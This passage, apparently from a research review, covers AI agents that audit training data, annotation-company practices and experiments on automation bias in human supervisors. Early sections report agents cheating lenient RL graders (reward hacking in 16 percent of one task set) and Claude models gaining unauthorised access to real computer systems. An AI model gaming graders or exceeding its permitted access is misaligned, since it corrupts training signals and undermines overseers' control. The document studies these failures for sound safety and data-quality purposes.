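Collections of reinforcement-learning tasks are also small enough for agents to investigate, and it is easier to identify the harm a faulty grader could do than the harm from a bad line of text. Random grading mistakes tend to cancel out, as Zhang noted, but systematic leniency can do real damage. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the graders too permissive reduced the trained model's true capability by 7 points. But weak tests did little harm to Zhang's small models, so the damage seems to depend on how the tests fail and what the model learns to exploit.

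*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers used agents to check command-line tasks that they had bought from vendors or generated themselves. They had agents attempt the tasks and discarded any that a strong model couldn't solve within a set number of attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also sound ones that are too hard for the model. It doesn't catch lenient graders, which make tasks easier to pass. The developers therefore had an agent try a list of known ways to cheat a grader, and discarded every task where it succeeded. People and automated reviewers also examined the tasks and the agents' attempts, and the developers repaired or discarded tasks with faulty graders. When they found a new type of flaw in a batch, they expanded their definitions to include it.

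An agent that cheats a grader provides unusually good evidence that the grader is flawed, because anyone can rerun the attempt and see it earn the reward. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that a grader is sound, since a more capable agent might succeed. Rajan describes another audit in which agents found ways to cheat 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16 percent. A language model and a manual check confirmed the cheats.

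Few of these audits measure how many faulty tasks they let through. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* does, for artificial websites on which agents train. Its checker estimated that 94.8 percent of the tasks could be completed after repairs. A separately written program put the figure at 92.9 percent. The researchers replayed a random 240 tasks and put it at 91.7 percent, so the checker's estimate was about 3 percentage points too high. In 2.3 percent of cases, the checker had passed a task that was impossible according to both the separate program and the researchers, compared with 12.4 percent for the unrepaired websites. The researchers were auditing their own method, but they did examine tasks that the checker had passed.

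### Faults that laboratories found in their own training

Some faults can't be seen in any single item. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI traced this to a reward it had used in reinforcement learning to teach an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI compared the reward's scores for answers to the same problem with and without the two words. Answers with those words tended to score higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

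OpenAI had applied the reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but it found that later training can spread a rewarded style to a model's other behaviour. It retired the personality in March, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained the creatures' names. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy personality.

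A reviewer who read only one of these answers would have had little reason to object to a goblin. The fault was a preference that became clear only across many pairs of answers, although a simple count was enough to find it once somebody suspected the word. Filtering by word is imprecise because it can also remove a folk tale in which the goblin belongs, and it works only for traits that are visible in the text.

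Anthropic has searched its models' training records for misbehaviour. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary, it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts with tools that summarise text and then summarise the summaries. This makes the volume manageable, but the final reader sees only what each round of summaries kept. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. After these incidents, the company renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

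Anthropic also had an agent review a draft assessment of its own models, including how it handled data. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes and called the draft largely faithful, but pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A line-by-line filter could easily let a leaked test question through, because nothing is wrong with the question itself. To recognise the leak, an auditor has to know that the question belongs to an evaluation.

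## What people still do: reports from annotation companies and laboratories

Laboratories buy much of their training data from annotation companies, which recruit people to write, rank and correct examples. Some of these companies now have AI agents check their annotators' work, and have published accounts of how they divide the checking between agents and people. The companies wrote these accounts to win customers, and they chose which of their self-reported figures to include.

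### How two companies divide the checking

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes review at three levels: single annotations, whole datasets, and the people who produce them. For single annotations, the company uses Archie, a system that turns a project's specifications into checks that AI models run on every annotation. Some checks are a single call to a model, which makes them judges rather than agents. Others use tools, search the web or have several models debate. An automatic procedure improves the prompts by repeatedly testing them against a set of ideal examples. Scale AI requires Archie to match expert reviewers before deployment.

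The company checks whole datasets for problems that checking items one at a time would miss, such as too little variety or too many similar tasks. It combines these measurements into a score meant to predict how much the data will improve a model. It also estimates whether a language model wrote contributors' answers, looks for suspicious working patterns, and matches contributors to projects that suit their skills.

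TELUS Digital, another supplier, has a "QC agent" made up of different language models, which score each piece of work separately and then vote. The system first splits the work into small parts, such as the steps of a proof. In a legal analysis, the parts would be the legal principle, its application to the facts, and the conclusion. If the work falls short, the author gets it back with specific comments.

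| | Scale AI | TELUS Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Human experts | Project managers, who write the rubric |
| What the models check | Every annotation | Every submission, part by part |
| What people review | "Edge cases" | Work that has passed the panel |
| Published results | Laboratories accept 97% of the data on the first pass | Pass rates of 95% and 85% in two batches, and about 7% more output |

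The two companies put people at different points, so different mistakes can go unnoticed. At Scale AI, a wrong annotation that the models pass with high confidence may never reach a person, and the company doesn't explain how it identifies edge cases. At TELUS Digital, experts see the work that passed. But if the panel flags good work, the author has to defend it, and an author in a hurry may instead change the answer until it passes. TELUS Digital also offers clients a version with no human reviewers.

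Neither company gives its system's recall or precision, or the share of items that people read. A high acceptance rate shows that clients rarely objected, but they may have accepted data that was wrong. OpenAI had recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro before finding that many of its tasks were broken. Scale AI's requirement that Archie match expert reviewers would mean more if the company gave a number and confirmed that the test examples were not the ones used to tune the prompts.

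*Scaling Data Quality in the Era of LLMs*, a conference talk centered on the platform of a third supplier, Toloka, also proposes combining AI agents with human oversight. The companies agree on this general approach but give little detail about what the people do. Research projects that describe their own annotation are more specific.

### The work that stays with people

People have to decide what counts as a fault. An agent can apply a rule consistently, but the rule often depends on what the data is for. Zanoli and colleagues, for example, kept ambiguous requests that OpenAI might have counted as faults. For *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work in spreadsheets, a team of five experts met regularly to settle difficult cases and agree on standards. About 40 percent of the tasks needed at least one round of revision, and more than 20 tasks needed three or more.

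People also supply the labels that developers use to test automated reviewers. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, a model's verdicts count towards the automated score only if the model agrees with human labels often enough. To save human reviewers effort, the software highlights the relevant claims and shows a label proposed by another model. This can lead reviewers to accept the proposed label without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias, so they have to choose a label from the full list of options rather than just click "approve".

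That rule requires reviewers to act, but they have still seen the proposed label. If it sways them, the reference set will contain some of the first model's mistakes, and a judge that makes the same mistakes will look more accurate than it is. It would be safer to have people label at least part of the reference set before they see any model's answer, as OpenAI's engineers did for SWE-bench Pro.

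When a model flags an item, a person usually decides whether it is faulty. *Finch* used ChatGPT 5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as extra checkers, and human experts verified every possible fault the models flagged. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected conversations between people and AI assistants, GPT-4o looked for poor work in each batch, and then the paper's first author read the remaining annotations to catch what it had missed. This second reading takes a lot of work, but without it the researchers couldn't have known whether the model was missing bad work.

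Someone must also decide what to do about a confirmed fault. The engineers who revised SWE-bench Pro rewrote faulty instructions but withdrew tasks with faulty tests. In *SimulatorArena*, the researchers deleted substandard annotations and barred the workers responsible, about 6 percent of the total, from future tasks. Wrongly rejecting an annotator's work can therefore be worse than wrongly filtering out a line of web text, because the annotator may lose their income.

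Someone has to be accountable for the result. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project in which people and AI caption videos together, uses pay to enforce this. Annotators earn a bonus for correct captions and lose it if a reviewer has to fix their mistakes. Reviewers earn $15 for a set of captions from an accurate annotator and up to $35 for a set full of errors, since there is more to fix. This gives reviewers a motive to report errors that aren't there, so they pay a penalty when they are wrong. Senior staff handle regrading requests and randomly audit the reviewers' work. The project's largest cost is training annotators before they start.

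Many annotators have no such protection. In *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), ten data workers in China and Australia described their jobs. They often don't know whether a person or an AI agent assesses their work, and they have little right to appeal. Appeals would also help the companies, because an annotator who disputes a rejection is checking the agent's flag for free. Without appeals, a company may never learn about many of the agent's false alarms.

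### Paying people not to use AI

Contractors and reviewers who work on some of OpenAI's data may not use AI at all. Cox (2026) based *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, his report for 404 Media, on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. A contractor who admitted using it showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

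The companies that supply the contractors, not OpenAI, seem to have carried out the dismissals. One of them, Mercor, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor's impression was that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.

The rules also cover the reviewers who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI to review or to write feedback, and the ban includes Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished suspiciously fast, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would teach people how to hide AI use.

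Mercor says it hires people for their "expertise and judgement". In one project, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rated whether the answers were too flattering or presented ChatGPT as if it were human. The rating is useful because it records how a person judged the answer. If a contractor has a chatbot do the rating, OpenAI pays far more than it needed to for a chatbot's opinion and believes it came from a person. If the chatbot favors flattering answers, its ratings will reward the fault that OpenAI was paying people to find.

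Copied ratings would also spoil any test of an automated reviewer. To take invented figures, suppose that a model agrees with 80 percent of the ratings that people make independently. If contractors secretly copied 30 percent of the test ratings from that same model, the measured agreement would be

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%.

The model would seem to improve as more contractors cheated. So a company that tunes its agents to match human reviewers, as Scale AI does, needs to know that the reviewers did the work themselves.

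OpenAI used agents to audit SWE-bench Pro, but a researcher could check those agents' claims by running the code. No similar test can show whether a person would find an answer too flattering. There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping AI out of rating answers than out of checking facts that anyone can verify.

How well the ban works is less clear. Scale AI and TELUS Digital both use software to detect AI-written text, a kind of tool that the guidelines for OpenAI's contractors reject. None of the three accounts gives an error rate for its method. The guidelines' method, which treats fast work and frequent dashes as signs of AI use, could also flag people who wrote the text themselves.

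Keeping AI out does not guarantee good judgment either. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes rated answers at random, or chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. Those ratings are worse than a chatbot's. To catch this, a company could have several people rate the same answers and look for raters who disagree with everyone else, though it would have to avoid punishing honest minority opinions.

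### What has happened to annotators' jobs

Annotation companies and their clients made large cuts in 2025 and 2026. The published reports don't show that auditing agents caused any of these cuts.

In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 annotators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. They made up a third of the annotation team, and staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, according to The Decoder. The company was cutting generalists and planned to hire ten times as many specialists in fields such as science, medicine and finance. There is no sign that agents had taken over the generalists' work.

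Two months later, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives the official reason as "project scope changes". Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor then offered the workers places on a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24 percent cut. The work evidently still needed people.

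The outsourcing company Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi in April 2026, after Meta ended its contract. Workers interviewed for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) linked the decision to a newspaper investigation of Meta's camera glasses.

Automation played a clearer part in the cuts at Covalen, a Dublin company that moderates content and labels data for Meta. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that the company announced 420 job cuts in November 2025 and later found other positions for 108 of the affected workers. In April 2026, it proposed to cut another 700 jobs from a staff of about 2,000. Annotators held about 500 of those 700 jobs, according to Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*.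 Meta said it would rely less on outside suppliers and use more advanced AI systems for work such as content moderation.

The workers' union gave a different reason in The Irish Times' *Meta contractor Covalen plans to make 700 workers redundant at Dublin operation* (2026), arguing that Meta was cutting staff and contracts to pay for its spending on AI. Both explanations could be true. Even if Meta's systems did replace some of these workers, the systems were meant to moderate posts, which is a different job from auditing a dataset.

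The closest evidence of replacement concerns GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters assess answers from Google's AI. Slashdot quotes *Wired* on internal documents, which suggest that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that more than 200 people lost their jobs. Some heard that the project was winding down, while others suspected it was because they had complained about pay and conditions. The documents don't show that the automatic rater was ready or that it led to the cuts.

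Employers' explanations for layoffs also warrant some caution. In CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*, Ben May of Oxford Economics suspects that some firms blame technology for layoffs that were caused by overhiring.

Other figures point to growth. Data annotators came fourth on LinkedIn's 2026 list of the fastest-growing jobs, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *If you want a new job in 2026*. The World Economic Forum (2026) includes them among 1.3 million new AI-related roles but doesn't give a separate count. LinkedIn's list is based on changes to its users' profiles between 2023 and 2025, as Social Media Today explains, so it doesn't reflect the cuts of 2026. Profiles also don't show how much work people get, so someone who labels images for two hours a week counts as much as someone with a full-time job.

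Yang's interviews help reconcile the growth with the cuts. All ten workers said they were getting less work over time, and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower. Highly qualified specialists in rich countries could earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour, but that work was rare. Most of the interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, which often paid 6 dollars a day or less. Ten people can't represent a global industry, but Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) describes a similar change at Scale AI. The company began with basic labelling and gradually recruited better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees.

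To show that auditing agents reduce employment, someone would have to compare the hours of human review on similar projects with and without them. TELUS Digital claims that its system reduces the need for large pools of reviewers in early checking, but it gives no figures for hours or jobs. It reports a 7 percent increase in output, which is small enough that it could have occurred with little change in staffing.

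### Why developers should still read the data

If agents check every item and contractors handle the exceptions, the people who train a model may never look at its data. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advises developers to inspect the data before they write any model code. He says he likes to spend hours scanning thousands of examples, and that he has found duplicates, corrupted images and wrong labels this way. He also regards a trained network as a kind of compressed version of its dataset, so a developer who knows the data can often work out where a strange prediction came from.

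Karpathy wrote this long before auditing agents existed, and software can now do some of the work he describes, such as finding exact duplicates. His point about understanding the model still holds, because a developer who reads only an agent's summary misses whatever the agent left out.

People who read the data also find faults that nobody has thought to define. An agent that checks data against a list of known problems tends to miss one that isn't on it, such as OpenAI's goblins. Readers can also find that a standard is too strict, as Henriksson and colleagues did when they restored lines that GPT-4o mini had flagged.

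A developer can read only a tiny part of a large corpus, and can't judge a chemistry answer or a document in Asturian without knowing the subject or the language. Some faults can't be seen in any single item. Each extra reader can also intrude on people's privacy, because the ChatGPT conversations that contractors rate sometimes contain personal information.

These objections limit how much developers can learn from reading, but they don't justify reading nothing. Spending a few hours on a random sample takes little effort compared with training a model. Developers will learn more if they include items that the agent passed and write down their own judgment of each item before looking at the agent's verdict. Where the developer and the agent disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the written standard doesn't match what the developer meant.

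## Experiments on people who check an AI's findings

A developer who judges a random sample before looking at the agent's verdicts is working as a reviewer, who opens every item in the batch and decides whether anything might be wrong with it. Someone who supervises an auditing agent instead gets the items that the agent flagged, each with a verdict and a persuasive explanation, and decides whether the agent is right. The supervisor seldom sees the items that the agent passed.

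The auditor in the earlier example flags 12 of 20 faulty items and 4 sound ones. A supervisor who accepts every flag makes 4 mistakes and one who judges every flag correctly makes none, but both leave 8 faulty items in the dataset. The supervisor also reads the agent's argument before forming a view. Someone who has just read that a test requires an unstated file name will look at that line first, and may not notice that another test checks nothing.

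Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on people before testing language models, distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss problems that the machine did not point out. In a data audit, accepting a wrong flag is an error of commission, and overlooking an unflagged fault is an error of omission. More careful reading may catch an additional fault in a flagged item, but it cannot catch a fault in an item that the supervisor never opened.

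### CriticGPT: people and a model look for the same bugs

OpenAI ran an early test of people working with an AI critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. It read a question and the program, then quoted parts of the program and commented on what was wrong with them. It did not run the code, so it was a judge rather than an agent.

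McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so that the bugs would be known in advance. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. If anything, the rule made the test harder for the model, since it was meant to exclude bugs that the model always found. A separate set of programs contained naturally occurring bugs that contractors had already noticed.

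Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the programs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. Raters then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the known bug, whether it left out any serious problems, and whether it listed any invented or trivial problems.

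CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in over 80 percent of comparisons on the inserted bugs and 63 percent on the natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and the contractors' unfamiliarity with some Python libraries. However, CriticGPT also reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

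For the joint reviews, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. These reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unaided contractors'. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60 percent of the time.

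The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. This improved the model's precision but did little for its recall, as one would expect when supervisors work from a finished list.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how much CriticGPT complained. It produced 28 candidate critiques of each program, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*h*,

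where *r* is a score that predicts how highly a person would rate the critique, *h* is the number of passages it quotes, and λ sets how strongly the choice favours longer critiques. Raising λ caught more real bugs and produced more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would give the best training data, because they would have had to train a separate model with each one to find out.

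OpenAI tested CriticGPT on real training data, using answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6 percent of "flawless" answers that poorly. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped contractors notice problems, because CriticGPT had also chosen which answers they reviewed. Some contractors may have lowered a rating because a wrong critique convinced them. In the other 76 percent of flagged cases, contractors did not think CriticGPT had found a serious problem.

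### Accepting a wrong verdict

CriticGPT's invented bugs reached the final reviews because some contractors let them through. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measured this kind of error more directly. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

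When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct grades fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Experience helped, but the share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public followed incorrect advice at rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the answer. The mammogram results show that specialists can have automation bias too, but the survey suggests that a mathematician checking a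 flagged proof would do better than a crowd worker.

The closest experiment to a data audit with ordinary annotators is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. They had planted the errors, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

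Annotators caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 percent of figures that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. They could spot a swapped digit by looking at the table, but they had to understand why a figure didn't count to reject one that was in the table.

Everyone in the experiment saw an AI suggestion, so it is unclear how many of these errors people would have made without one. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures.

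### Overlooking what the machine did not flag

Researchers can measure errors of omission only if people have a chance to find something by themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* didn't give participants that chance, but Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, where they planted 48 faults in 12 small programs. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started without an AI review, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a fake AI review that listed every planted fault.

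GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50 percent, exactly the same as developers with no help. Suppose they had searched as thoroughly as the unaided developers, and that what they found had been independent of what GPT-4 found. They would then have reached about

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%.

The shortfall could arise without automation bias if people and the model notice the same easy faults, but the developers' comments suggest that they also searched less widely when they started from GPT-4's review. The unaided reviews covered 484 different lines of code in total, while the reviews that started from GPT-4's covered 371 and tended to stay on the lines it had flagged. GPT-4 missed a serious and fairly obvious fault in a program for converting numbers to hexadecimal, which used base 8 instead of base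 16.

The assisted reviews caught no more of the planted faults than the unaided reviews, although they listed an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7. Developers kept 89 percent of the problems GPT-4 reported, but two outside developers judged its additional problems to be less severe than the planted ones. A manager who counted comments would therefore have thought that the AI had improved the reviews more than it had.

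When the fake review listed all the planted faults, most developers reported all of them, but they didn't save any time because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in time or accuracy.

The developers in this experiment could see the whole program and could have checked other parts of it. A supervisor who receives only the flagged items from a dataset can't check the rest, so the problem is probably worse in a real audit than in the experiment.

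### Stronger models and less certain items

GPT-4 is old, and later models make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a study of people who check whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. The study's AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. Alone, the assistant judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people without help were right 75.1 percent of the time.

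The assistant's confidence predicted its accuracy well. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, a majority vote of unaided people was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the assistant. Giving only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show these people. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance. Each condition had different participants, about 72 on average. The table gives individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences.

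| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

The assistant's full output helped people the most when it was right but was among the most harmful forms when it was wrong, so it produced no reliable gain overall. People relied on it too much despite several warnings that it could be misleading. Evidence without a verdict was the only form that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Majority votes among people who saw this evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 percent.

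In a later round, the evidence no longer helped. People from the same pool had become better at the task, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7 percent. Output that included verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than no help. The first result may also be partly due to chance, since evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences.

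In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a wider range of questions, with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception detection. Sending people the questions on which the model was uncertain raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a gain far too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

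The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The model's confidence also barely helped identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. Companies such as Scale AI send people the "edge cases", which works only if the system's uncertainty shows where its mistakes are.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong was not statistically significant. The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance. It is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the Google DeepMind result, because people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong. However, participants tended to settle on the first suggestion,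 even when the second was correct.

GPT-5-mini was a small model when OpenAI released it in 2025, and the participants were not specialists. None of these experiments had specialists supervise a current agent that opens files and runs tests. As agents improve, supervisors will see fewer wrong flags and may check less carefully. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this over a very short run. People whose first three suggestions were all correct did no worse on the next seven than people whose first three were all wrong. A supervisor who has confirmed several hundred flags in a row might behave differently.

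### When the suggestions become the answer key

A model's suggestions can also distort the data that developers use to measure the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 labels for a person's reasons, such as "Family & Friends". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

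When annotators worked alone, 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by a majority of them. When they could see the suggestions, that share rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the presentation. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but took longer, between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds alone, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

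Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each set of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the difference in the human labels. Llama 3.1, tested in the same way with its own suggestions, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

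The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

These labels are a matter of interpretation, and the unaided annotators often disagreed with each other. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have shown the assisted annotators something they had missed. Even so, a developer can't use the assisted labels as independent evidence of GPT-4's accuracy.

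The same problem affects any audit in which people read the agent's report before confirming its flags, as the data engineer did for ELT-Bench. The inflation is probably smaller for ELT-Bench, because a database query either reproduces a value or doesn't. It could be large for questions such as whether an instruction is fair.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some experimental evidence supports having people judge before they see the machine's view. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by both *Trusting the Tool* and Jain and colleagues, found that people rely less on bad advice if they must first make their own decision. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI also made their own judgments first. Tufano and colleagues suggested showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own, but did not test this.

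The drawback is that a supervisor who judges every item first is doing a reviewer's job again. People may also dislike working this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried one tool that presented its review upfront and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code. It would take less work to require independent judgment on a random subset of items and compare the results with the rest.

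Hiding the agent's verdict worked in the Google DeepMind experiment, at least until people had practised, but it is harder to do in an audit. Supervisors who receive only flagged items know the agent's verdict on every one, even if the screen doesn't show it. To hide the verdicts, the organisers would have to mix in items that the agent passed. That is a sensible design, but none of these experiments tested it on people supervising an audit.

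**Requiring evidence for each flag** helps most when the supervisor can check the evidence quickly. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A failing test that anyone can rerun meets this condition, but a page of confident reasoning about chemistry may not. In the Google DeepMind experiment, quoted evidence alone did no harm, but people relied on it too heavily when it came with the assistant's reasoning and verdict. Evidence should therefore let supervisors reach their own conclusion, and more text supporting the agent's conclusion could increase over-reliance. Requiring evidence also doesn't help supervisors find faults that the agent never flagged.

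Planting known errors is a well-established way to measure how well people check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of planted omissions. An audit could deliberately flag some sound items and pass some faulty ones to measure how often a supervisor accepts each kind of mistake.

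But measuring mistakes doesn't necessarily prevent them. The annotators who began with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards, though supervisors might improve if someone told them which errors they had missed. None of these experiments compared supervisors who expected planted errors with supervisors who did not. Planted errors are also hard to make similar to natural ones. The bugs inserted for the CriticGPT study were harder to spot and more severe than those contractors found in ordinary work.

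Limiting how many items each person checks may help, but none of these experiments varied that number, so they don't show where to set the limit. Large time savings seem unlikely, since neither the developers nor the annotators worked faster with help.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people correct less when correcting takes more work. Half of their annotators had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also threw out fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others). If missed faults matter more than false alarms, an audit should let supervisors reject a verdict without supplying the correction. Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no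 meaningful difference. The sum was small, and people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

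## How many items a person must check

Even a supervisor who judges every flag correctly can fix only the items they open. This matters more when the agent has missed many faults, and people can estimate how many it missed by checking a random sample of the items it passed.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditing agent goes through 10,000 records, of which 500 are faulty. It has 80 percent recall and a 4 percent false-positive rate, so it flags 400 of the faulty records and 380 of the sound ones.

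| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 780 | 9,220 | 10,000 |

A person who checks all 780 flags without making a mistake will confirm 400 faults and dismiss 380 false alarms, but will miss the 100 faults that were not flagged. They might then wrongly report that the dataset is now clean and that 4 percent of its records were faulty, rather than 5 percent.

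The flags could look the same whether 100 or 600 faults remained. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know the agent's recall or check records it didn't flag.

### Correcting the flag rate

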